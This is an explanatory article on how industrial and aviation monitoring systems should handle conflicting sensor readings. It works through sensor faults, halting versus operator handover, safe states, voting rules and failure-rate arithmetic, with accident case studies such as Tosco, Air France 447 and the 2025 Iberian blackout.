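# When automated systems should halt on conflicting monitoring readings, and when they should leave the decision to operators

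## What the decision is and who can make it

Refineries, aircraft, data centres and cloud services are monitored by sensors and software, whose readings sometimes conflict. Designers have to decide beforehand what the system does when that happens. Suppose a pressure vessel must shut down at 12 bar (one bar is roughly atmospheric pressure at sea level). It has two transmitters, which are sensors that send their readings to a control room. Transmitter A reads 9.8 bar and transmitter B reads 12.4 bar. If A is right, the pressure is 2.2 bar below the limit, but if B is right, the vessel should already have shut down.

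The designer has four responses to choose from. The system can halt, taking the vessel to its safe state without waiting for anybody. A safe state is a condition that the vessel can hold and in which the hazard cannot develop further. The system can continue, which in practice means treating A as correct and logging B as faulty. It can run degraded, at reduced output, while someone resolves the conflict. Lowering the pressure by 1 bar should bring B down to about 11.4 bar, which is under the limit even if B is the accurate one, and a transmitter whose reading doesn't change as the pressure falls is probably stuck. Or the system can leave the decision to an operator, usually by raising an alarm.

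Asking the operator usually means continuing for now. Unless the designer provides otherwise, the vessel keeps running at whatever the pressure really is while the operator decides.

### How two readings come to disagree

Many conflicts start with a fault in one instrument. *Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which sets out a vocabulary of faults for building ventilation systems, distinguishes bias (the reading is off by a persistent amount), drift (the reading gradually moves away from the true value) and freeze (the reading stays constant while the true value changes). Any of these could explain the vessel's readings. A may have frozen at 9.8 bar while the pressure rose above that, or B may have drifted upwards over months.

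A working instrument can also give late readings. In its guidance on control systems, HSE, the British workplace safety regulator, asks designers to guard against blocked sample lines and sensing delays, and notes that signal filtering can affect how fast a sensor responds. If the pressure is rising quickly, A's reading could be out of date. *Seven minutes to failure* (Abhari and Tomlinson, 2023) describes a similar case at the Tosco refinery in California in 1997, where a gas analyser lagged so much that the operators did not have the data showing that a runaway reaction had begun.

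Calibration matches an instrument's output to known values. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, the calibration of a tower's level indicator was out of date and a redundant high-level alarm did not sound, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. One alarm had sounded at 3:05 a.m. But from 7:30 a.m. until the explosion at 1:20 p.m., the indicator showed the liquid falling back towards normal while the tower was flooding to 120 feet or more, as an investigator explained in EHS Today's *CSB on Refinery Blast*.

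The error may be deliberate, and tampering that builds up slowly looks like ordinary drift to an operator. The experiments in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) included a slowly growing bias in a flying vehicle's motion sensors. Conventional monitors raised no alarm, but a purpose-built measure of stability crossed its threshold an average of 6.8 seconds before the flight path visibly degraded.

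Sometimes both instruments are right. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) describes a refinery drum whose contents the crew assumed had cooled in the two days since a power failure. Only the material next to the walls had cooled, so the low temperature readings did not represent the core, which was still hot enough to keep breaking down petroleum. A and B could likewise both be accurate if they are on opposite sides of a partial blockage. Such readings appear to conflict only if one wrongly assumes that they measure the same thing.

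Software can separate some of these causes but not all of them. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves a limit for a single instrument. Write the reading *y* as the true value *x* plus the instrument's bias *b* plus random noise *n*:

*y* = *x* + *b* + *n*

Adding 2.6 bar to the true value *x* or to the instrument bias *b* produces the same reading *y*, so no analysis of that one stream of readings can distinguish a real rise from a biased instrument, unless the reading jumped faster than the process could physically change. In Klymenko's simulations, a detector using one channel attributed 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it noticed to the instrument and 176 to process changes. With a second channel, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. That second channel measured the rate of change and was simulated without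 instrument faults, so it gave much more help than A and B can give each other.

### What a disagreement is worth as evidence

Suppose that the vessel is uniform, so that A and B do measure the same pressure. Subtract one reading from the other and the true pressure cancels:

*y*<sub>B</sub> − *y*<sub>A</sub> = *b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub> + noise

The gap of 2.6 bar is strong evidence that at least one instrument is inaccurate, but it gives no information about the pressure itself. Lipták (2015) points out in *Safety Standards Must Be Made Simpler* that when a backup sensor disagrees with the main one, nothing indicates which measurement is correct.

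What remains is that one reading lies above the limit and one below. How much that is worth depends on how often each kind of error occurs, and some invented figures give a feel for the sizes. Say that each transmitter misses a real overpressure 2 times in 100, shows a false one 1 time in 100, and fails independently of the other. Two high readings then multiply the odds of a real overpressure by about 9,600. Two low readings divide the odds by about 2,450. One of each multiplies them by about 2. (If the two error rates were equal, the factor would be exactly 1.)

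So a conflict leaves the odds of a real hazard roughly where they were before the designer looked at either transmitter. Those odds are far lower than if both transmitters had raised an alarm, but nearly 5,000 times what they would be if both had stayed quiet. A system that treats the conflict as though nothing had happened ignores that difference. The figures somewhat overstate the strength of agreement as evidence, because real sensors share causes of failure.

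The likelihood of a sensor fault before anyone checks the reading matters a lot here, and people can misjudge it. Abhari and Tomlinson also recount a 1970 accident at Exxon's Bayway refinery, where a hot spot above the design temperature appeared in a reactor vessel. Corrosion had already ruined most of the vessel's temperature indicators, so the operators assumed another sensor had corroded and carried on as normal. Their guess was understandable given how many indicators had failed, but the vessel ruptured seventeen days later.

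### The layers that can act

McGuire, Lo and Mathiason of the instrument maker Emerson, writing in CEP (2015), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describe the layers of protection in a typical reactor in the order they act. The basic control system keeps the process at its targets in normal operation. If the process moves outside them, an alarm sounds and an operator intervenes, for example by shutting a valve. If that does not work, the safety instrumented system brings the process to its safe state, using separate sensors, logic and valves that serve only this purpose. The next layer is a relief valve, which opens before the vessel ruptures, followed by a dike or second vessel to catch what escapes, and finally the plant's emergency response.

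An ordinary spring-loaded relief valve responds directly to the pressure and reads no transmitter, so a conflict between A and B does not affect it. The other preventive layers all depend on readings, so it matters that they do not depend on the same ones. Suppose that transmitter A reads 2.6 bar too low and feeds both the controller and the trip. The controller holds A's reading at the target of 9.8 bar, which raises the true pressure to 12.4 bar, and the trip never fires because it receives the same low reading. One fault has caused the hazard and disabled the protection against it. The article in CEP therefore says that the control and safety systems should share no components, but acknowledges that real plants do not always achieve this. HSE goes further and tells assessors to count a failure of the control system as part of what starts the hazard, and to give the control system no credit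 for reducing the risk.

Separating the control and safety systems also settles some conflicts in advance. If A belongs to the control system and B to the safety system, the safety system halts the vessel based on B, whatever A reads, and nobody has to choose between them. HSE still recommends that the operator or the control system compare the two measurements. Doing so can reveal a gap of 2.6 bar while the vessel is still well below 12 bar. The decision is harder when A and B both belong to the safety system, or when the plant has only one set of sensors. When protective logic detects a faulty sensor line, HSE allows three reactions: raise an alarm, trip, or (where several sensors vote) disable the faulty element. These are versions of asking, halting and continuing, and the guidance does not rank them.

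The operator is also a layer of protection. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about 1 time in 10. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to 1 in 100, but HSE does not accept a lower figure.

### Two ways of being wrong

A safety system can fail to halt, or halt too late, when there is a hazard. This is a missed trip. It can also halt when there is no hazard, which is a spurious trip. *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes these as the two main failures of such systems. With two transmitters, halting when either one indicates a hazard makes missed trips less likely but spurious trips more likely, while halting only when both do has the opposite effect.

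| Rule | True pressure is 12.4 bar | True pressure is 9.8 bar |
|---|---|---|
| Halt if either transmitter reads 12 bar or more | Correct halt | Spurious trip |
| Halt only if both transmitters read 12 bar or more | Missed trip | Correctly continues |

Adding a second safety device that can act alone makes a plant more likely to stop in an emergency, but also more likely to stop for no reason. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, shows this with a pipeline that has two safety valves in series, either of which can stop the flow when it should or close when it shouldn't. Requiring two devices to agree reduces nuisance trips but doubles the exposure to a dangerous failure, as Control Engineering's *Hardware configuration of redundant safety integrated systems* points out. A third transmitter reduces this trade-off but doesn't eliminate it.

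Spurious trips cause lost production, but they can also reduce safety, as missed trips do. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, nevertheless classes spurious activation as a "safe" failure. Ye doubts this label because operators who see many false halts stop trusting the system and may bypass it, and because people make mistakes during the investigation and restart that every halt requires. Lundteigen and Rausand add that shutdown and start-up put stress on equipment. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips, though Ye finds that safety engineers often neglect this requirement.

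Even a correct halt can make operators less likely to halt the next time. In 1992 the operators at Tosco depressurised an overheating unit as their procedure required, which stopped the excursion but also started a grass fire at the flare. Management voiced concern about the wildlife preserve next door, and Abhari and Tomlinson suspect that the operators took this as a hint to avoid depressurising. When temperatures passed the limit in March 1996 and January 1997, nobody used the depressurising system.

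### Stop when in doubt, or ask when in doubt

The second of those occasions came two days before an accident that killed an operator and is one of the best arguments for halting automatically. It happened in a hydrocracker, a unit that uses hydrogen at high pressure to break heavy oil into lighter fuels. At 7:34 pm an outlet temperature rose from 628°F to 823°F in 40 seconds. The procedure called for immediate depressurisation if any indicator passed 800°F (427°C). Within five minutes one reading was above 1,200°F, three had dropped to zero and another showed 890°F. A lead operator called for an instrument technician, and a colleague went out to read the panel beside the reactor. At 7:41 a pipe ruptured, and the explosion killed the operator at the panel. The US environmental regulator investigated, counted 46 injured and estimated that the pipe had probably exceeded 1,400°F (EPA, 1998).

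Abhari and Tomlinson conclude that operators in doubt should believe the high reading, and that seven minutes is too short to rely on operators at all, so the depressurisation should be automatic. Alarm overload is another reason to automate. Chemistry World reports that more than 3,700 alarms went off at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo in the 12 hours before a fire that killed two employees in 2022. Lipták argues for automation in general, and with the least hedging. He would rather trust engineers who spent months working through possible emergencies than "panicked rookie operators running around in the dark at 2AM", and he wants a final layer of shutdown that nobody can switch off. He calls human error the leading cause of industrial accidents, but he supports this with a list of accidents and no statistics.

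The reason to ask operators is that they may have information the sensors lack. Lundteigen and Rausand's examples of false demands include sunlight that a detector takes for a fire, and a real flame from a welding job. Whoever approved the welding can dismiss that alarm at once, which the detector cannot do. On the vessel, the operator may know that a technician recalibrated B this morning, or may have a third gauge to look at. The best response may also be something other than a halt, such as starting a standby pump, and as Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) observe in *OperAItor*, neither the control system nor the safety system necessarily identifies it. Lipták's engineers did have months to decide on responses, but only for the combinations they thought of.

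Tosco is weaker evidence against this second view than it seems, because the operators there already had a rule that needed no judgement and had learned not to follow it. A runaway that takes seven minutes also doesn't settle what to do about a vessel that would take two hours to reach a dangerous pressure. The disagreement is mostly about how much time the operator has and whether they can find out something the transmitters cannot show.

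Stopping when in doubt is also safe only if the stop itself is harmless. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a valve on the outlet of a production separator (a vessel that splits oil, gas and water), whose spurious closure may itself create a hazardous event. If "halt" on the example vessel closes the outlet while the feed is still running, the pressure rises from a safe 9.8 bar toward 12 bar.

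## Finding out whether stopping is safe

A halt that closes only the example vessel's outlet is easy to fix by also shutting the feed and venting the contents to a flare, but somebody has to notice the problem at the design stage. Asking four questions about any proposed halt usually reveals such problems. Is there a safe state? How long does the system take to reach it? Can the system stay there, if necessary without power or attention? What could go wrong on the way there or back?

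Shutting the feed and sending the contents to the flare is a fairly safe way to stop the vessel. The valves move in seconds, the pressure starts to fall, and the vessel stays safe as long as the feed valve does not leak. Stopping this way means burning gas at the flare, which started a grass fire at Tosco, and restarting the vessel afterwards. If the designer can accept these consequences, the system can halt the vessel whenever transmitters A and B give readings on opposite sides of the limit, and technicians can find out later which transmitter was right. If stopping is dangerous, the designer needs better evidence about which reading is true before acting on either.

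### Safe states that hold, and some that did not

An industrial furnace is the usual example of a system that fails safe. A spring pushes the fuel valve shut and an electric current holds it open, so a power cut, a broken cable or a failed controller all stop the fuel. But the brickwork stays hot for hours, so if the furnace heats oil in tubes, the oil should keep flowing after the fuel stops. An automatic shutdown that stopped both could overheat the oil left in the tubes.

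Staying in the safe state can be harder than reaching it. The CSB's *Safety Digest* on start-ups and shutdowns describes a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, that had been idle for five weeks in 2002 and still contained 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene. The plant believed the column was isolated, but steam leaked in through manual valves and heated the chemical until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

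Stopping can also move a hazard elsewhere. At a BP Amoco plastics plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, a start-up ran into mechanical trouble downstream of the reactor, and an unusually large amount of half-reacted plastic went into a catch tank meant for such cases. There the plastic kept decomposing, foamed up and hardened in the pipes, blocking the vent, so pressure built up in the tank. Twelve hours after the attempted start-up, workers tried to open the tank's cover, which blew off and killed three of them.

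### Systems that have to keep working

Some systems cannot stop safely right away. An aircraft in flight has to land first, which can take hours over an ocean. A power grid can shut down without much damage to its own equipment, but the shutdown may endanger the public because hospitals, trains and telephones depend on the grid.

A nuclear reactor is a mixed case because the chain reaction can fail safe but the cooling has to keep working. Control rods stop the chain reaction in seconds, but the radioactive products in the fuel go on releasing heat, at about 6% of full power just after shutdown and still around 1% an hour or more later. In a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is roughly 180 megawatts at first and 30 later. A designer therefore has to ask the four questions about each function separately. The same applies to the furnace, where the fuel should stop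 but the oil should keep flowing.

When a function has to continue, the alternative to a halt is degraded operation, which also needs checking. The system must be able to hold the degraded mode long enough to resolve the conflict, and the mode should not rely on the disputed reading. Cutting the vessel's feed by a tenth relies on neither transmitter, but setting the controller to 8.8 bar relies on A if the controller takes its reading from A.

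### The risk of shutting down and starting up

In process plants, shutting down and restarting are themselves dangerous. *Startup Hazards* (2005), from the industry-sponsored Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), gives several reasons. Instructions are inexact, operators get little practice, tanks may be empty, and manual valves may be in the wrong position. There is also pressure to resume production, and people may have worked long hours during the shutdown.

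An automatic trip may leave the plant in a different state from a planned shutdown. *Understanding and Managing Risk during Transient Operations* therefore asks whether the emergency shutdown damaged the equipment, whether it left the equipment in a safe state other than the normal one, and whether the equipment needs a different start-up procedure. The CSB also wants plants to have written procedures for starting up after an emergency shutdown.

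Estimates of the share of accidents in these periods run from 8% to 65%, partly because they count different things:

- CCPS counted three start-ups of continuous process equipment among 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, which is 8%. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170.
- The CSB cites a 2010 study of refineries for a figure of 50%, which covers start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Chemical Processing's *Tame Your Transient Operations*, the article behind that figure, has a broad notion of such events that includes running a unit with a non-standard equipment configuration.
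- *Performing HAZOP of Startup/Shutdown Procedures* (2013), a conference poster, puts start-ups and shutdowns at about 65% and credits this only to "statistics".

The CSB also repeats two claims from CCPS that are hard to reconcile. The first is that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than during normal operation, which goes back to a 1992 collection of large property losses. The second is that most incidents happen during start-up, although it takes up little of a plant's life. If a plant spends 2% of its time starting up, and "five times more often" means five times as many incidents per hour, start-ups account for only about 9% of incidents. They would account for most incidents only if the plant spent more than a sixth of its time starting up. The two claims are consistent if "five times" compares the number of incidents rather than the rate.

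Start-up looks more dangerous per hour than normal operation on any of these figures. Under the same 2% assumption, even the 8% share means about four times the hourly risk, and a 50% share would mean about fifty times.

None of this evidence isolates restarts after a spurious trip, the case that matters most here. Many of the worst start-ups followed long outages. At Bayer CropScience in West Virginia in 2008, for instance, a vessel exploded and killed two people when the plant restarted a unit with a new control system, equipment that nobody had tested and calibrated, and operators without enough training on the new controls. A restart one hour after a false alarm, with the same crew and equipment, may well be safer, but it may also involve more time pressure and valves in unplanned positions. A designer should count the restart as a risk, but the published shares do not measure how large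 that risk is.

### Air France 447: handing over in flight

When an autopilot shuts off in flight, the aircraft cannot stop, so the pilots have to take over. This happened on 1 June 2009 to an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board.

The A330 calculates its airspeed by comparing two pressures. Forward-facing tubes called Pitot probes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and other sensors measure the pressure of the surrounding air. At high altitude, ice crystals can collect in the tubes faster than the heaters clear them, and the indicated speed then falls far below the true speed. These blockages generally last a minute or two.

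The aircraft has three separate systems for calculating speed. If fewer than two of them give valid data, the autopilot disconnects. In what Airbus calls normal law, the flight control computers limit the angle at which the wings meet the air, so the aircraft cannot stall (lose lift because that angle is too steep) even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. When the speeds disagree too much, the computers fall back to alternate law, which removes the limit but keeps a stall warning.

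The captain had left the cockpit to rest a few minutes before the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05. The automatic thrust control disconnected next, and the less experienced of the two copilots said, "I have the controls." The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the control law changed to alternate. The flight recorder did not store the speed on the right display, which was in front of the copilot flying. The aircraft began to roll to the right, and the copilot corrected to the left and also pulled the nose up.

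Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the other copilot said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. He was right about both. But the nose soon rose from about 2.5 degrees up in the cruise to 11 degrees. He read out the system messages in no clear order and told his colleague several times to descend. The copilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

The left display became correct again after 29 seconds. At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. The copilot who was flying set the thrust levers to take-off power and kept pulling the nose up. About fifteen seconds later, all three displayed speeds were valid and agreed. The conflict between the instruments had lasted about a minute. He continued to pull up after it ended, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet before it began to fall.

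The captain came back at about 2:11:42. In the next few seconds the speeds became invalid again and the stall warning stopped, although the stall was at its deepest and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. Later, when the copilot who was flying correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid and the warning sounded again. The recordings end at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

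The BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, listed both the instruments and the crew among the causes of the Air France 447 crash. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the bureau's finding of "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path" alongside the inconsistent airspeed readings and the autopilot disconnection.

Disconnecting was a defensible choice, since an autopilot that followed a false reading of 60 knots could have done serious harm. But the crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude, with false speeds, a different response to the stick and no protection against stalling. The best response was fairly simple and would have been to keep the nose and the thrust roughly where they had been in the cruise and wait for the ice to clear. Neither setting depends on a Pitot probe. An automatic mode that held them for a minute might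 have been a better fallback than a sudden handover, although it would need testing in turbulence and would be wrong if the aircraft really were slowing down.

A designer who writes "the pilot takes over" has therefore specified an action that can fail, and should give it a failure rate as they would for a valve. Both copilots had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, so training did not reduce the rate to zero. One accident isn't enough to estimate the rate, because it doesn't show how many other crews took over safely in similar conditions. HSE's failure rate of 1 in 10 is for plant operators, and there is no obvious reason to assume a lower rate for a surprised crew at night.

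### The Iberian blackout: halts that add up

A solar farm can stop without endangering its own equipment by disconnecting from the grid, but this can contribute to a blackout. On 28 April 2025, wind and solar plants in Spain disconnected one after another, and within a minute and a half Spain and Portugal had lost power.

The mechanism involves reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage. In the half hour before the blackout, grid operators had damped two episodes of oscillation, partly by reconnecting lines and cutting exports. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that these measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power.

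Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that the reactive power they absorbed was a constant fraction of their output, whatever the voltage. When large plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts from 12:32, they absorbed less just as the voltage was rising. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the effect for a power factor of 0.98:

500 MW × tan(arccos 0.98) ≈ 500 × 0.203 ≈ 100 MVAr

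At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada tripped on overvoltage. It had been delivering 355 megawatts and absorbing 165 MVAr (the counterpart of megawatts for reactive power), so its loss removed more absorption than the whole earlier reduction. The voltage rose further. Another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 megawatts across several provinces a second later, bringing the total to about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. By 12:33:24 the last link to France had disconnected.

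The 400 kV grid near Granada was at 417.9 kV just before the first of these trips, below the Spanish limit of 435 kV. The operator's reading and the plant's could both be correct, even though they appear to conflict. Albustami and Taha point out that a protective relay may measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, which can be too high while the transmission voltage is acceptable. According to EPRI, an electricity research institute, fast changes on the 400 kV side did cause overvoltage on the 220 kV side.

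It is less clear how many of the individual halts were sensible. Overvoltage can ruin equipment, so a plant has good reason to disconnect at some point. But Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some plants had thresholds below the required limits, and that some tripped instantly where a short delay would have let a spike pass. Even plants that followed the rules had little margin, since they only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV and the grid could run at up to 435 kV. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that investigators could not establish the cause of most of the later trips. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from the panel convened by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, attributes the collapse to a combination of factors, including weak voltage control, with no single root cause.

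Asking operators to decide would not have helped by then. They switched the shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected. Albustami and Taha report that the panel found manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds. A degraded mode that suits one hazard can also make another worse. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation. Bialek notes that disconnecting customers reduced the load on the lines again and tended to push the voltage up.

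The grid needed the plants to stay connected and absorb more reactive power as the voltage rose. The panel recommends this kind of voltage control for generators, checks on their protection settings, and automatic switching of the reactors. Albustami and Taha propose also calculating whether one trip would push the voltage at neighbouring relays past their thresholds. In simulations on five test grids, their method flagged every event that set off a second trip within the relays' response time, but it has not yet been shown to work on a live grid.

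Halts can spread through overloads as well as high voltage. In the Czech Republic on 4 July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line and generation in the area then fell unexpectedly, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A 220 kV line became overloaded and disconnected. The area's two remaining connections then tripped, and its grid collapsed because it had too little generation. Data centres can cause similar trouble from the demand side when they disconnect from a grid together.

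After the Iberian grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, several attempts to restart parts of Spain failed. Power Magazine reports that the Spanish transmission system was fully restored at about 4 a.m. the next day, more than 15 hours after the collapse. Anyone who designs a halt for one of many similar units should therefore ask how many others would halt at the same moment for the same reason, and what load the remaining units would then have to carry.

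### Safe states compared

The times below are rough and vary between designs.

| System | Safe state | Time to reach it | Risk of stopping | Acceptable degraded mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example pressure vessel | Feed shut, contents vented to a flare | Seconds to shut the feed, minutes to vent | Fire at the flare, restart | Less feed and lower pressure |
| Furnace heating oil | Fuel off, oil still flowing | Seconds for the fuel, hours to cool | Overheated tubes if the oil stops too | Low fire with normal oil flow |
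| Nuclear reactor | Chain reaction stopped, cooling running | Seconds, but cooling must continue long afterwards | Overheated fuel if cooling fails | Reduced power with full cooling |
| Airliner in cruise | On the ground | Minutes to hours | Loss of control after a sudden handover | Steady pitch and thrust until the speeds agree |
| Solar or wind farm | Disconnected from the grid | Under a second | Higher voltage at neighbouring plants | Stay connected and absorb reactive power as voltage rises |
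| National grid | None that still serves customers | Not applicable | Blackout lasting many hours | Shed some load, if the problem is too little generation |

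## Comparing and voting on the readings

A well-designed system checks each reading in several ways before halting on it or ignoring it. Some checks use only that reading, and others compare it with other readings or with what is physically possible. The system then applies a voting rule to the remaining readings to reach a decision.

### Checking one reading at a time

A range check rejects readings that a working sensor could not produce. Many industrial transmitters send their reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the example vessel's transmitters cover 0 to 20 bar, they send 4 milliamps at zero pressure, so the check can distinguish a broken wire, which carries no current, from an empty vessel. A's 9.8 bar corresponds to 11.8 milliamps and B's 12.4 bar to 13.9, so both pass.

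A freshness check rejects readings that are too old, usually based on a time stamp or counter in each message. It measures the age of the message rather than of the measurement. The slow gas analyser at Tosco might well have passed, because a new message can contain a reading of gas from several minutes earlier.

How a reading changes can also help identify a fault. If the feed can raise the pressure by at most 1 bar a minute, a jump of 2.6 bar in a tenth of a second is probably an electrical fault. A reading that never changes is suspicious too, since working sensors normally show some noise. However, heavy filtering or a very steady process can make a healthy sensor look frozen.

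### Comparing readings with each other

Two healthy transmitters rarely agree exactly, so the designer sets a deviation limit. If each of the vessel's transmitters is accurate to 0.1 bar, a limit of 0.5 bar leaves some room for noise and small differences in location. A gap of 2.6 bar far exceeds that limit. Most designs also add a delay timer, so the system reacts only if the gap lasts, say, three seconds.

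The timer uses up time that the halt may need. In *The ins and outs of safety instrumented systems*, Len Laskowski, a safety consultant at Emerson, tells McMillan and Weiner that the safety system should respond within half of the process safety time, which is roughly the time from the initial upset to the accident. If the vessel has 60 seconds, the sensor, timer, logic and valve have 30 seconds between them. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2008), which reprints the guidance to IEC 61511, gives the example of a valve that must close within 5 seconds of a vessel reaching its pressure limit. A three-second timer fits within a 30-second limit but would take up more than half of a 5-second one.

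With three transmitters, the system can use the middle reading. If one transmitter fails, the middle reading still lies between the two good readings or equals one of them, however wrong the failed transmitter is. The system therefore doesn't have to identify the failed transmitter before using the reading. McMillan adds that the reading furthest from the middle is the most likely to be wrong, so technicians know which transmitter to check first.

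Suyama, in *Functional Safety Analysis of Safety-Related Systems Using Majority Decision*, also uses the middle reading to detect faults. If three sensors are healthy and differ only by random noise, each should supply the middle reading about a third of the time. Suyama's method counts how often each sensor did so in the last *N* samples and calculates

γ = (3/*N*) × Σ(*n*<sub>j</sub> − *N*/3)²

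where *n*<sub>j</sub> is the count for sensor *j*. With 30 samples, equal counts of 10 give γ = 0. If one sensor has failed and never supplies the middle reading, the counts are about 0, 15 and 15, which gives γ = 15. This is above 9.21, the threshold at which healthy sensors would fail the test about 1% of the time, so the system goes to its safe state.

The method is elegant but would be hard to use as it stands. Suyama assumes that healthy sensors have no fixed offset, but a real transmitter that always reads 0.1 bar low would rarely give the middle reading, so it would look faulty. The example also uses one sample a minute, so collecting 30 takes half an hour. A test with a 1% false alarm rate that runs every minute will probably stop a healthy plant within days. Suyama assumes these halts are harmless and so leaves them out of the hazard calculation.

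### Comparing readings with physics

Readings of different quantities can also contradict each other. Suppose that liquid flows into a tank at 6 cubic metres an hour, 2 cubic metres an hour flow out, and the tank's floor area is 2 square metres. The level should rise by

(6 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2 metres an hour

or half a metre in 15 minutes. If the level reading stays flat, then the level sensor or a flow meter is wrong, or the liquid is going somewhere else. That last possibility may be a leak, so the system should not simply assume a bad sensor. At Texas City, where the level indicator showed a fall as the tower flooded, a comparison of this kind might have exposed the indicator.

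Errors in the flow meters add up over time. If the inflow reads 2% high, the calculated level rises 6 centimetres an hour faster than the real one. This hardly matters over 15 minutes, but the difference reaches 60 centimetres after ten hours. The check therefore works best over short periods, or with regular corrections from a trusted level measurement.

A thermometer could settle the conflict between A and B if the vessel held boiling water with only steam above it. Water boils at about 179°C at an absolute pressure of 9.8 bar and at about 189°C at 12.4 bar. A reading of 189°C would be strong evidence for B. It would be better evidence than a reading from another pressure transmitter of the same type, because a thermometer is prone to different faults. This check would not work if air had mixed with the steam or the thermometer responded slowly.

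### Voting on A, B and a third transmitter

Engineers write a voting rule as "M out of N", so 2oo3 means that the system halts if at least two of three sensors call for it. Suppose the vessel gets a third transmitter, C. These are the results with A at 9.8 bar, B at 12.4 bar and a limit of 12 bar:

| Rule | C reads | Middle reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 (A and B only) | – | – | Halt |
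| 2oo2 (A and B only) | – | – | Continue |
| 2oo3 | 12.2 bar | 12.2 bar | Halt |
| 2oo3 | 9.9 bar | 9.9 bar | Continue |
| 2oo3 | 11.1 bar | 11.1 bar | Continue |

The middle reading is at or above 12 bar exactly when at least two of the three readings are. Comparing the middle reading with the limit therefore gives the same result as 2oo3 voting.

The third reading is strong evidence if C fails independently of the other two. With the invented error rates used earlier, one high and one low reading multiply the odds of a real overpressure by about 2. If C also reads high, the three readings together multiply the odds by about 190. If C reads low, they divide the odds by about 25.

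In the last row, C is 1.3 bar from both A and B, and no two transmitters agree to within the deviation limit of 0.5 bar. The voting rule still gives "continue" because only one reading is above 12 bar. A designer should treat this case separately, for example by halting the vessel or cutting its feed, because the rule depends on at least two transmitters working.

### How often each rule fails

Kenexis' *Safety Instrumented Systems Engineering Handbook* (2017) gives simplified formulas for comparing voting rules, based on a technical report by the International Society of Automation. The formulas estimate the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the sensors fail to call for a halt when a hazard occurs. This probability depends on λ, the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices until the next test, and *T*, the time between tests.

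The formulas follow from averaging over that time. If a transmitter works at the start, the chance that it has failed by time *t* is about λ*t*, which averages λ*T*/2. 1oo2 misses a hazard only if both transmitters have failed, and the chance of this is (λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)²/3. 2oo2 misses it if either has failed, so the chance is about 2λ*t*, which averages λ*T*. 2oo3 misses it if any of the three pairs has failed, so the chance is about 3(λ*t*)², which averages (λ*T*)².

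For spurious trips, λ<sub>s</sub> is the rate of failures that make a transmitter falsely signal a halt, and *R* is the repair time. Under 1oo2, either transmitter can cause a spurious trip, so the rate is 2λ<sub>s</sub>. Under 2oo2, either can fail first, and the other must fail before technicians repair the first, so the rate is 2λ<sub>s</sub> × λ<sub>s</sub>*R*. Under 2oo3, any of the three can fail first, and either of the other two can fail before the repair, so the rate is 3λ<sub>s</sub> × 2λ<sub>s</sub>*R*.

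The table uses λ = 0.02 per year, *T* = 1 year, λ<sub>s</sub> = 0.05 per year and *R* = 8 hours (0.00091 years).

| Rule | Failure on demand | Result | Spurious trips | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λ*T*/2 | 0.01 | λ<sub>s</sub> | 0.05 |
| 1oo2 | (λ*T*)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2λ<sub>s</sub> | 0.10 |
| 2oo2 | λ*T* | 0.02 | 2λ<sub>s</sub>²*R* | 0.0000046 |
| 2oo3 | (λ*T*)² | 0.0004 | 6λ<sub>s</sub>²*R* | 0.000014 |

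A single transmitter misses 1 real hazard in 100 and causes a spurious trip once every 20 years. With 1oo2 voting, where either of two transmitters can trip the vessel, the system misses about 1 hazard in 7,500 but has a spurious trip once every 10 years. With 2oo2, where both transmitters must agree, there are almost no spurious trips, but the system misses 1 hazard in 50, twice as many as a single transmitter. 2oo3 voting, where two of three transmitters must agree, seems to combine the advantages of both, with 1 missed hazard in 2,500 and a spurious trip every 73,000 years.

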